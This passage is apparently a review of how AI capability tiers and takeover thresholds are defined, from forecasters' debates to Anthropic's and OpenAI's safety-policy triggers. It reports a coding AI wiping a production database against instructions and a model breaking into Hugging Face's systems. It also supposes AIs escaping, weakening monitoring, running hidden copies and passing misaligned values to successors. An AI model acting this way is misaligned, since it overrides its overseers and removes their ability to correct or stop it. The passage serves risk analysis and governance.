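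The second defect concerns cost. Greenblatt originally required the AI to cost half as much as a human, but then realised that its success would change the prices. Say an AI can do a consultant's work for $50 an hour when consultants charge $200. As employers switch to the AI, consultants have to charge less and demand pushes up the price of the chips it runs on. If both end up at $100, the AI is no longer cheaper and would drop out of the tier, even though its abilities haven't changed. Greenblatt suggested using the wages and compute prices that earlier trends would have produced without AI taking over the work, so that the AI's own effect on prices doesn't change its tier.

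The AI Futures Project uses the same name for a slightly weaker tier, in which the AI only has to be at least as good as top experts at "virtually all" tasks. One reader objected that this definition is useless unless the project specifies what "virtually all" means, because the last few percent of tasks could be much harder than the rest. The project's model does include a figure, since it requires the AI to be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, given a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare. The AI doesn't have to do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI computing power.

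This is stricter than automating 95% of tasks, because a job isn't fully automated if one essential task still needs a person. It is also more lenient about whole professions. A commenter asked whether the tier includes visual and spatial work, such as designing a machine with hundreds of moving parts that fit together and can be built easily. An AI that was very bad at such work could still pass the 95% test if few enough jobs depended on it. Under Greenblatt's wording, whether that AI qualified would depend on how many exceptions "virtually" allows.

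### How much counts as AI research

The definition of a superhuman AI researcher also leaves open which work it covers. Newman at first took the term to mean an AI that is superhuman at what people with the job title "AI researcher" do. But producing a better model also takes other work, such as collecting data, designing tests and building the simulated environments in which models train. Newman argued from Amdahl's law that the work AI couldn't do would limit the overall speedup.

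Greenblatt replied that each tier should refer to the AI's weakest relevant ability. A superhuman coder has to beat all research engineers at all research engineering, and a superhuman AI researcher has to beat all human researchers at whatever task would otherwise become the bottleneck. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* explains that Newman accepted this reading and withdrew his objection about what would happen after each tier, but thought he might have to raise his estimate of how long the tiers would take to reach. On this broad reading, a superhuman AI researcher comes later than on the narrow one but speeds up progress more.

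Lifland confirmed that he meant to include everything researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to make AI better at AI research. He was inclined to leave out data collection. The forecast also excluded using new models to generate training data, though he wasn't sure this was right. The same kind of work was also a problem for Greenblatt's definition of labour acceleration.

Greenblatt's sense was that the AI would have to be better than humans at basically everything except vision. He later softened this to being competitive with the best human experts. Newman asked why vision should be an exception, and whether the AI would need to be a superhuman creative writer to improve the creative writing of its successors. Greenblatt didn't think so, because human researchers don't have to be great writers to train a model that writes well, and there are ways to improve a model's vision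 that don't require superhuman sight. He thought the AI would need most of the underlying abilities that humans have, including the ability to learn from few examples, and could then pick up most other skills quickly.

So the broad definition doesn't strictly require vision or creative writing, but an AI that met it would probably be good at nearly everything. This puts the superhuman AI researcher only a little below top-expert-dominating AI, and vision is perhaps the main difference.

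Even the superhuman coder might have to be very general. Lifland pointed out that coding projects lasting months are often vague and hard to evaluate partway through. Training an AI to do them may therefore be about as hard as training it for work with no clear right answer. Newman concluded that a superhuman coder would be close to AGI. If he is right, the coder, the researcher and the top-expert-dominating AI are close together, and a safety plan that relies on having the first well before the last is unlikely to work.

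Newman wanted someone to write down everything that goes into making a new model. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt, named after O\*NET, a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI lists over sixty tasks in six categories, including watching training runs for faults and keeping large clusters of chips working. It rates each one from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

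A complete list still wouldn't settle where the tier belongs, because AI might not need to do everything on it. For example, human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, but AIs may have other ways to share what they learn. Epoch AI also acknowledges that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. If so, an AI could improve its successors without any help and still be unable to do the best human researcher's job. Cotra's tests and the automated-coder test avoid this problem because they depend only on how fast the work goes once the people have left. But they provide less information about what the AI can do, which people designing safeguards also need to know.

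## Defining an AI that could take over

The labour multiplier and the replacement tests compare an AI with the people whose work it does. The definition of takeover-capable AI compares it with everyone who would try to stop it, and their strength depends on much more than the AI. Suppose two governments hold identical copies of a model, but one has rivals with models nearly as good and the other has no serious rivals. The model might let only the second government seize lasting control, and testing the model alone would not reveal this difference.

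How dangerous a skill is also depends on who holds the model. Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm. Skill at running a large bureaucracy adds little for a president who already has one, but it could greatly help a small group planning a coup.

Whether an AI could take over also depends on the rest of the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the older term "decisive strategic advantage" for the position of a state whose lead in AI lets it dominate its rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that any such advantage is relative. If AI improved weapons gradually, other states could start their own projects and roughly keep up, or use force to stop the leader before it got far enough ahead. The leader would also have to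 stop nuclear powers from credibly threatening to retaliate. An AI might therefore be decisive if it arrived suddenly but not if it arrived at the end of a slow race. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about AI takeover, arguing that much stronger AIs will arrive in a very different world if AIs about as good as people at software, AI research and computer security exist for several years first.

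### What counts as losing control

A definition of takeover-capable AI also has to specify what a takeover is, and people disagree about that. Policy documents usually use the broader term "loss of control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares two definitions that large groups of experts negotiated. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report covers only AI that operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A coding AI recently wiped a company's production database after being told not to change anything. That arguably fits the European definition, but it doesn't fit the second, because people easily regained control.

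An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date". According to the paper, the early literature treated it as a single threshold, with a system either under human control or not. Later work added cases in which people gradually lose influence over society without any AI trying to seize power. A tier defined by the ability to seize power would not cover these cases.

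Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them specific enough to estimate the economic damage. They sorted outcomes into three degrees. Deviations do less than about $1.4 billion of damage, bounded loss of control does great damage that people can eventually contain, and strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. They used the same damage estimate to rate both how severe each scenario was and how hard it would be to interrupt, so their chart doesn't show the difference that matters most for takeover, between a huge disaster that ends quickly and a lasting loss of power.

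Stix and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet say exactly what level of a given ability makes loss of control realistic, partly because several abilities might combine to cause it. (METR has tried a measurable proxy, a time horizon of 40 hours, which Kwa called an initial guess at a warning level in a comment on *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*.) Instead of a capability tier, they describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get by itself, enough ability, resources and permissions to cause loss of control if it is misaligned or malfunctions. Whether a model creates this state depends heavily on what it is used for. In their example, a military AI that only transcribes archived documents poses a very different risk from one in a targeting system.

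### Greenblatt's first definition

Greenblatt wanted a term for the AI itself. His first definition of takeover-capable AI, which readers debated in 2025, assumed that no other actor had powerful AI. An AI qualified if, under that assumption, an attempted takeover would have a better than 25% chance of succeeding. The AI could help its developers grab power, work with an adversary of the United States, or escape and build a more powerful AI under its control, which would then take over.

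The assumption has an obvious attraction. Without it, an AI could drop out of the tier because a competitor released a similar model.

One critic thought that current AI might already meet this definition, because the definition assumes no competition. Suppose a leading AI company knows that nobody else will have powerful AI. It can keep improving its models until it has a huge advantage over the rest of the world. If it then tried to take over, 25% might be a fair estimate of its chance of success. The same applies to a hostile government with the same monopoly. In both cases, the chance of success comes mainly from the assumed lack of competition, and today's model contributes very little.

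Such cases are hard to exclude because the definition deliberately includes takeovers that happen through a later, stronger AI. The critic wondered whether Greenblatt meant to rule out current systems because they are tools people use, and not yet agents that can "assist" or "partner with" anyone.

The critic suggested requiring that the AIs themselves end up holding power, whether people knowingly help them or are manipulated into helping. This would clearly exclude current systems. It would also exclude an obedient AI that helps a general become dictator, and the critic doubted that Greenblatt meant to leave such cases out.

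### The revised definition

Greenblatt agreed that his definition was problematic and made the situation hard to reason about. He then proposed that an AI is takeover-capable once plausible interventions on known human-controlled institutions within a few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover.

An AI can meet this definition in two ways. It might be able to take over by itself, even if outsiders put heavy pressure on the institutions involved. Secretly running copies of itself on OpenAI's computers wouldn't be enough if outsiders could stop the takeover by forcing OpenAI to greatly improve its security and controls. Alternatively, a group of people might be able to use the AI to seize power almost immediately and then resist any intervention.

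Under the revised definition, someone who discovers a dangerous situation before an AI reaches this tier can warn the world, and governments or company boards have time to act. Once an AI reaches it, a warning is much less useful because human institutions can no longer easily influence what happens. The revision also seems to exclude today's AI, as long as governments could still impose controls on the companies that run it.

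This definition is hard to apply because a "plausible" intervention can mean either one a government is able to carry out or one it probably would. In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt said he could easily imagine the risk from AI being manageable but "brutally mismanaged in practice", and compared this to the response to COVID. A government might have the legal power to shut down a data centre in a day but spend a year arguing about it. The AI in that data centre is not yet takeover-capable under the first reading, but may be under the second.

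The critic also asked what plausible intervention would keep China's chance of takeover below 25% if no other country could build powerful AI. China could develop its own supply chains and put its chip factories and data centres underground, so stopping it permanently would be extremely difficult and costly. Either delaying China has to count as preventing a takeover, or "plausible" interventions have to include very drastic ones.

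Greenblatt replied that he meant delay to count. He was trying to describe the point where "aggressive intervention by a bunch of parties" might still come too late.

This deals with the objection if the delay is long enough to be useful, but he didn't specify how long that is. Sabotage that sets a programme back by five years gives other countries time to catch up or negotiate, while a three-week setback may achieve nothing. The length needed also depends on what people would do with the extra time, so the definition again depends on how prepared the rest of the world is.

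### Comparing two futures

The critic also proposed replacing the question of whether an AI could take over with two questions that seemed closer to what people care about. The first is when it would be catastrophic for an adversary to steal a model. The second is when it would be catastrophic for a model to seek power while nobody controls it. The critic turned each question into a comparison between two possible futures.

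Theft of current models counts as catastrophic if it makes an AI-assisted takeover much more likely, for example at least twice as likely. The comparison is between two futures. In one, the leading AI projects immediately get security good enough to protect all their future model weights. In the other, adversaries steal the projects' current weights before the projects get equally good security.

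Both futures include good security later so that the comparison isolates the effect of stealing the current models. If security stayed poor, stealing a model this month might appear to make little difference, because thieves would probably get it or its successor soon anyway. Comparing permanent security with a theft followed by ordinary security would make current models look more dangerous than they are, because most of the difference in risk would come from thefts of later, more powerful models.

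For power-seeking, the critic compared two futures. In the first, the leading projects immediately become good at judging this risk and never again deploy a model they would have been better off not deploying. In the second, they reach that standard six months later. If the delay at least doubles the chance of takeover, a power-seeking model that nobody controls is already a catastrophic risk.

The critic chose to assume good judgment about deployment, rather than skill at aligning or controlling models, because assuming that companies can align their models would remove a major danger from the comparison. One major fear is that companies won't have any competitive AI that is also aligned, and will have to choose between deploying a misaligned one and losing to rivals who do.

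These tests are closely tied to decisions. A company deciding whether to spend another billion dollars on security needs to know how much harm the theft of its model would do, more than whether the model could conquer the world unaided. Greenblatt had nevertheless rejected notions like these because they seemed even worse to think about than his own. Each test requires forecasting two futures and taking the ratio of two very uncertain probabilities, while his definition requires forecasting only one future.

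Requiring theft to double the risk also makes the test depend too much on the starting risk. In the same interview, Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at around 35 or 40%. If someone thinks the risk would be 40% with all future weights secure, theft would have to raise it to 80% to count as catastrophic, and a rise to 70% wouldn't qualify. Yet a rise from 0.5% to 1% would. If the risk were already above 50%, no theft could qualify, because the risk couldn't double. The critic offered the factor of two only as an example, and a test based on the added percentage points would avoid this problem.

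Both tests also describe a moment in time more than a particular system. If a company released three models during the six-month wait, the comparison wouldn't show which of them added the risk.

### AI that no longer needs people

Cotra finds it confusing to forecast directly whether AI could take over the world, partly because it isn't clear what counts as takeover. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, proposes forecasting a self-sufficient AI population instead. This is a set of AI systems, along with the chips, robots, factories and power supply they depend on, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

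The AIs would have to repair their buildings and power plants just to keep running. To grow, they would eventually have to mine quartz, make it into silicon wafers and chips, and find new materials when the old sources ran out.

This milestone bears directly on the most extreme kind of takeover, because AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But AIs might take power much earlier, by persuading or forcing people to do the physical work for them, and Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place. She also finds the milestone useful for thinking about nearer risks. A model that tried to take over this year would probably try to depend less on people, and its developers could look for signs of that.

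Self-sufficiency depends on how widely people have deployed AI as well as on what it can do. An AI might be able to run every power plant in the world, but if people still ran them, it might not be able to replace those people fast enough after a sudden disaster. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of the definition. She expects companies to automate the whole chain of AI production within a couple of years of having AI that can run it, and says that anyone who doesn't expect this disagrees with her about the future in an important way.

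In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss weaker versions of the milestone, based on how many people the AIs would still need. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, AIs trying to take over could rely on people they had coerced or who had willingly joined them. Tracking this number would give early warning that the all-or-nothing version can't. Nobody seems to have worked it out yet, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how the number of people needed shrinks.

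Lee doubts the number could fall to thousands any time soon. He expects robots to do 95–99% of many jobs and people to do the rest, and those people would have to be in many places. If the AIs need something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. He also thinks much of what workers know isn't written down. He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that AIs could learn these jobs beforehand, because automating them is profitable, or could work them out by trial and error.

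Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Their disagreement is more specific than most disputes over AGI have been, since both can name evidence that would change their minds, such as the cost, durability and manual dexterity of humanoid robots.

On Cotra's account, takeover may become possible before AI is self-sufficient, but trivial only some time afterward. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she applies her idea of supremacy, the stage at which people only get in the way, to producing AI and everything it runs on. By that stage, she expects every country to rely entirely on automated armed forces, and taking over the world would be trivial for AIs that wanted to. She places this well after AI first becomes barely self-sufficient.

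### Substantial risk and overwhelming power

Writers have argued over terms for distinguishing an AI that could possibly take over from one that could do so trivially. One forum writer proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI so far beyond humanity that people could resist it only by changing just as drastically themselves, or by using other very capable AIs to guard the whole world. Another participant objected to the word "overwhelming" because whether an AI overwhelms people depends on their countermeasures as well as its intelligence. The participant argued that an AI much weaker than humanity might win if people organised only a fraction of their strength against it.

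That participant wanted to distinguish AI that poses a substantial risk of takeover, which might not be superintelligent, from AI so capable that trying to control it is basically hopeless, even if it has few resources and faces many restrictions. Monitoring, limited permissions and a well-rehearsed shutdown could prevent a takeover by the first kind. These safeguards are close to useless against the second kind, so people would have to rely on its goals being right or on never having built it.

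Some AIs couldn't overwhelm anyone themselves but could build a successor that would. The same participant thought it very likely that a moderately superhuman AI could build such a successor within months or years if it received or stole the necessary resources, but much less clear that it could do so with very few resources. People can therefore still manage such an AI by limiting its access to chips, but it would be too late to start restricting chips once an overwhelming AI exists.

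It can also be unclear which AI to assess. A company might run a hundred thousand copies of a model, each harmless alone. Another participant in the discussion argued that the better the copies can coordinate, the more people should think of them as a single system. The most cautious approach is to compare all the world's machine intelligence with as much human intelligence as people can coordinate.

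### One AI under every definition

Suppose one company has a 10x AI, and its nearest rival is a year behind. The company has excellent security, runs the AI only in its own data centres, and monitors it closely. People still run the factories and power plants that the AI depends on.

| Definition | Is the AI in the tier? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's first version | Probably | The assumption that nobody else has powerful AI |
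| The AI itself must end up in power | Probably not | Its own abilities |
| Greenblatt's revised version | Probably not | Whether outsiders could still step in |
| Theft at least doubles takeover risk | Unclear | What a thief could do with it |
| Six months of poor judgment at least doubles the risk | Depends on the company | How carefully the company already deploys its models |
| State of vulnerability | Depends on the company | The AI's access and permissions |
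| Self-sufficient AI population | No | People still run the physical economy |
| Too powerful for any human check | No | The company can still contain it |

Greenblatt's first definition requires assuming that nobody else has powerful AI, although in reality the company's rival is only a year behind. On his 2026 formula, a 10x AI makes overall progress about 2.7 times as fast, so after two years the company would have made more than five years of progress at the old pace. Under that assumption, if the company wanted to take over, its chances could easily exceed 25%.

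The revised definition probably excludes this AI, because a government could send in inspectors, demand tighter controls or cut the power within weeks. But an AI with the 10x label could still qualify. It might be roughly as smart as a median engineer but so good at hacking that its owners could use it to disable a government almost overnight.

The theft test assumes that the theft happens, so the company's excellent security is irrelevant. A thief could catch up with the company immediately and then use the AI to speed up its own research. But the company would soon have better models, which the test assumes nobody can steal, so the thief might quickly fall behind again, especially if it had fewer chips. The AI would qualify if the theft raised the risk of takeover from 10% to 20%, but not if the risk rose only to 15%. Probably nobody can forecast accurately enough to tell which of these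 would happen.

The effect on power-seeking risk depends on how the company already behaves. If it already has good judgment about what to deploy, a six-month delay in getting good judgment changes nothing. If it is careless, it may have time to build and deploy a much stronger successor, because those six months contain about sixteen months of progress at the old pace. Greenblatt pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AIs inside a company might give the next model misaligned values, which would then persist until later AIs took over. Only the AIs working on the next model would have to cooperate. A 10x AI that had no chance of taking over itself might therefore still make a takeover much more likely.

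Now suppose the company gives the same AI control of its security systems and lets it buy computing power elsewhere. Its score on the labour scale stays at 10x, and it is no closer to self-sufficiency. But it could now weaken the monitoring and run copies where the company can't see them, which might be enough to create a state of vulnerability. If the copies spread so widely that governments couldn't find and stop them within a few months, the AI could also become takeover-capable under Greenblatt's revised definition.

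## The thresholds AI companies have written into their safety policies

The safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI both include thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, while OpenAI's highest is a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months. An AI that could do the research by itself would also meet either threshold.

### Tripwires and limit evals

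Both policies grew out of if-then commitments, in which a company promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls such a capability a tripwire. By then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published such thresholds, which Google DeepMind calls "critical capability levels", but none had explained how it chose them. Karnofsky didn't fault them for this, because waiting for thorough research might have taken years while AI kept improving.

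He wanted a tripwire to meet four conditions. The capability should have a plausible way to cause enormous harm, such as a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage. The harm should be difficult to protect against, because a company can adopt easy protections without waiting for a tripwire. The capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon, and its description should be specific enough to design a test from.

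Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research is AI that can do everything the main research teams at a top AI company do, at a similar total cost. It also covers AI that dramatically speeds up progress "by any mechanism" compared with 2022–2024. This second condition includes AI that makes research far faster but still needs people for one part of it, which the replacement tiers can miss. Karnofsky considered this capability important partly because the top research teams were small, probably no more than a few hundred people each. An AI that could do their work might therefore be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers.

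A limit eval is the hardest test of a capability that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, an AI might have to guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task that is as difficult as making a weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, so companies would mostly rely on cheaper ones, chosen so that any AI able to pass the limit eval could pass them too. An AI that fails one of these cheaper tests probably lacks the dangerous capability, but one that passes may or may not have it, so the company needs a harder test. If an AI passes the limit eval, no harder test is left, and Karnofsky thinks the company should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the AI has the capability, and act accordingly.

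A tripwire works best for capabilities that an AI can show in a self-contained exercise. But the most convincing test of whether an AI can speed up AI progress would be to let it do a research team's work for several months and see how much faster the company's models improved. If the AI succeeded, the acceleration that the tripwire was supposed to warn about would already have begun.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

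Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set two thresholds for AI research. AI R&D-4 was the ability to do, without human help, all the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. AI R&D-5 was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

Effective scaling is growth in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in method. A model would meet AI R&D-5 if Anthropic observed or projected two years' worth of this growth in a single year, measured against the pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that in a typical year of that period, training compute grew 4.2-fold, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements after the main training run contributed a further factor of 3, though this last figure was only an informal estimate. Multiplying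 these gives about 35-fold growth a year, so two years of growth in one would be 35², which Anthropic rounds to 1,000-fold.

At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights against thieves who don't work for a state. It also had to make a written case that it had identified the most pressing risks from misaligned models and reduced them to an acceptable level. At AI R&D-5, the security had to stop thieves backed by a state, and Anthropic expected that it might need even stronger security.

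Anthropic also had an easy-to-run test of the kind Karnofsky recommended. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic would consider both thresholds ruled out. This test is probably no longer useful, since METR estimated that the best models' 50% time horizon had reached about twelve hours by early 2026.

Version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, described the acceleration as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, issued that April, Anthropic (2026) specified that it meant the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and said the clarification didn't significantly change the substance of the policy.

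The two readings nevertheless differ greatly. Under Greenblatt's 2024 formula, with a 25% penalty for the compute bottleneck, doubling researchers' productivity makes overall progress only 1.3 times as fast. Kwa estimated that AI was accelerating labour at Anthropic by about 2.5x in the second quarter of 2026. If he was right, Anthropic had already passed the threshold on the productivity reading but was well short of it on the overall-progress reading, which it chose.

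Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a model can meet the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This is a much higher standard than replacing an entry-level researcher, and is close to the first half of Karnofsky's tripwire.

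Anthropic can also meet the threshold if its models collectively improve fast enough, even if no single model can replace its staff. It must "observe or expect" the pace of progress to double, meaning "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline pace. Under the policy, this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Zinner explains that Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continued.

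These conditions fix a problem with the 2025 test, which specified how much effective compute had to grow but not what had to cause the growth. A leading company that bought far more chips would have moved closer to the old threshold even if people were still doing all the research. But the new conditions require more judgment, because someone has to estimate how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI, which nobody can observe.

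The word "expect" allows Anthropic to act before the speed-up appears in its models, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met the threshold on this basis. Waiting for observed results would mean acting late, because a faster trend in test scores reflects research that people and AIs did months earlier. But outsiders need Anthropic's forecasts as well as its data to check the decision.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

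OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with how they worked in 2024.

OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and keeps up that pace "sustainably for several months". In OpenAI's example, a jump like the one from its o1 model to its successor, o3, would have to take only four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

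OpenAI set the High level because self-improvement may be starting to accelerate by then. By that point, it wants to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security it will need at the Critical level. The only protection it requires specifically for High self-improvement is strong security. At the Critical level, it fears that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than it can identify and deal with them through oversight, and that people could lose control of the AI. It separated self-improvement from other kinds of autonomy in 2025 because a sudden acceleration would be hard to track and possibly impossible to reverse.

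Once a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified protections that would meet a Critical standard. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI hadn't yet specified these protections. The length of the halt therefore depends on how soon OpenAI does so.

OpenAI has since faced this question in cybersecurity, where the same rule applies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. It paused many experiments with Astra until it could move them to more secure systems, but continued some where the new requirements were already met. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and set out stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI released Astra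 later that month. If OpenAI handled Critical self-improvement in the same way, the halt could be partial and last only weeks.

In August OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the framework, shortly after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the change as a rewrite prompted by models that were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. OpenAI's stated reason was that developing and testing models inside the company was becoming riskier, so its safeguards had to cover training as well as release.

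The rewritten framework does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. It had published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, but that document explains how OpenAI complies with new laws, and OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The self-improvement levels from April 2025 therefore seem to remain in force.

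### The thresholds on the labour scale

Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up both describe overall AI progress. Greenblatt's conversion formula gives a rough estimate of the labour acceleration each would require. If software accounts for two-fifths of progress, as in his 2024 version, overall progress doubles when software improves 3.5 times as fast (2/5 × 3.5 + 3/5 = 2) and becomes five times as fast when software improves 11 times as fast. The compute bottleneck raises the labour acceleration needed in both cases.

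| Speed-up | No tax | 25% tax | 50% tax | Greenblatt's 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall progress doubles (Anthropic) | 3.5x | 4.3x | 6x | 5.3x |
| Overall progress is five times as fast (OpenAI) | 11x | 14x | 21x | 34x |
| Software alone improves five times as fast | 5x | 6.3x | 9x | 19x |

Under these assumptions, Anthropic's threshold falls between 3x and 10x AI, while OpenAI's is beyond 10x AI. The gap between the two thresholds is much wider than the difference between "two" and "five" suggests. The hardware contribution stays the same, so all the acceleration has to come from labour, and each further increase in overall progress takes much more labour.

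The bottom row of the table matters because OpenAI doesn't specify how much extra computing power a new generation of models may use. If better methods alone could produce a generational improvement, software would have to improve only five times as fast, and a 10x AI would be enough under any of the three fixed taxes, though not under the 2026 formula.

Anthropic's figures from 2025 suggest that reaching its threshold would take less labour acceleration. Its 35-fold normal year consists of about two doublings from computing power and three from better methods, so software accounts for about three-fifths of progress. With that share and the same three taxes, doubling overall progress would take labour acceleration of about 2.7x, 3.2x or 4.3x.

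The baseline also makes a large difference. Suppose AI progress had already become 1.5 times as fast as the 2018–2024 average for reasons other than help from AI, such as more staff and spending. AI would then have to speed it up by only a third to reach twice that average, which requires labour acceleration of about 2.1x with a 25% tax. Anthropic's current policy guards against this by also comparing the new pace with the fastest extended progress seen without much help from AI.

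OpenAI's High level is harder to convert because it compares the AI with extra staff. One assistant for every researcher would at most double the number of people working, and Greenblatt considers extra people much less useful than faster ones. High therefore probably corresponds to labour acceleration of less than 2x, well below 3x AI. OpenAI also uses a 2024 baseline while Greenblatt uses January 2023, but AI probably sped up research only slightly in between.

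OpenAI's leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, may come after its lagging one, a sustained fivefold speed-up in progress. On Greenblatt's formula, a fivefold speed-up requires software to improve 11 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that software would improve 5 times as fast with a superhuman coder and 25 times as fast with a superhuman AI researcher. If their guesses are roughly right, progress would be five times as fast before OpenAI had a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator could still come later, because the speed-up must last for several months.

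### The case against OpenAI's red line

The forum essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026) objects that OpenAI would stop far too late. It dismisses the leading indicator because an AI that does research better than the best humans is already past the point where a warning would help. Under the lagging indicator, if "several months" means six and progress jumps to five times the 2024 pace and stays there, about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before OpenAI had to halt.

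Six months at five times the normal pace makes two and a half years of progress, and the time spent speeding up would account for the rest of the three years. The estimate depends on how many months OpenAI means by "several". Three months would give only fifteen months of progress, plus whatever was made while speeding up. But the critic also expects progress to keep accelerating past fivefold, which would make three years too low. That much progress could take a frontier AI company from an AI that its staff understand well to one several generations ahead of it.

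The critic prefers Anthropic's threshold, a doubling. It would come much earlier on the labour scale, and Anthropic doesn't have to wait several months to confirm it.

The essay also argues that nobody could measure whether OpenAI had reached its threshold. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, say how many months it means, or give a test for a superhuman research scientist. Yet its framework requires a category to be measurable before OpenAI tracks it in this way.

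The critic argues that the available measurements are poor, citing Epoch AI's estimate that pretraining methods double in efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% confidence interval), a roughly threefold range. Progress in reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, which have produced many of the recent gains, is even harder to measure. The critic therefore suggests that a fivefold speed-up might already be within the measurement error.

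That objection goes too far for this estimate, since a fivefold change is larger than a threefold range. It is stronger against the threshold the critic prefers, because a doubling is smaller than the range. A lower threshold is reached earlier but is harder to distinguish from noise. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by allowing itself to act on expectations, but then it has to rely on forecasts.

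OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold, and it has an obvious reason to conclude that it hasn't, because it would then have to stop developing its most valuable product. According to the essay, self-improvement was the only tracked category for which the safety report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 listed no outside evaluators. Outside groups, including government institutes in the US and UK, had tested the model's biological and cybersecurity capabilities. Outside evaluation of self-improvement is possible, since METR had already assessed whether an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, could speed up AI research enough to be dangerous.

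The critic's last complaint is that OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another company releases a comparably capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the other company, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception, and using it would have committed Anthropic to press the US government for regulation. Such exceptions are hard to avoid in a voluntary policy, because stopping one company doesn't remove the danger if its rivals continue, but they also weaken the threshold when competition is strongest.

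The critic instead proposes that OpenAI halt development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. An independent body would judge whether a model had passed that threshold. The critic admits that two months is somewhat arbitrary and maybe still too permissive, but thinks a concrete commitment matters more than the exact number. When one reader wanted to stop immediately, the critic agreed that this would be ideal but thought politicians would find a future threshold easier to accept.

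### From fixed triggers to risk reports

Anthropic made a stronger if-then commitment in its first policy, from 2023, than in its current one. It promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In version 3.1, Anthropic only clarifies that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

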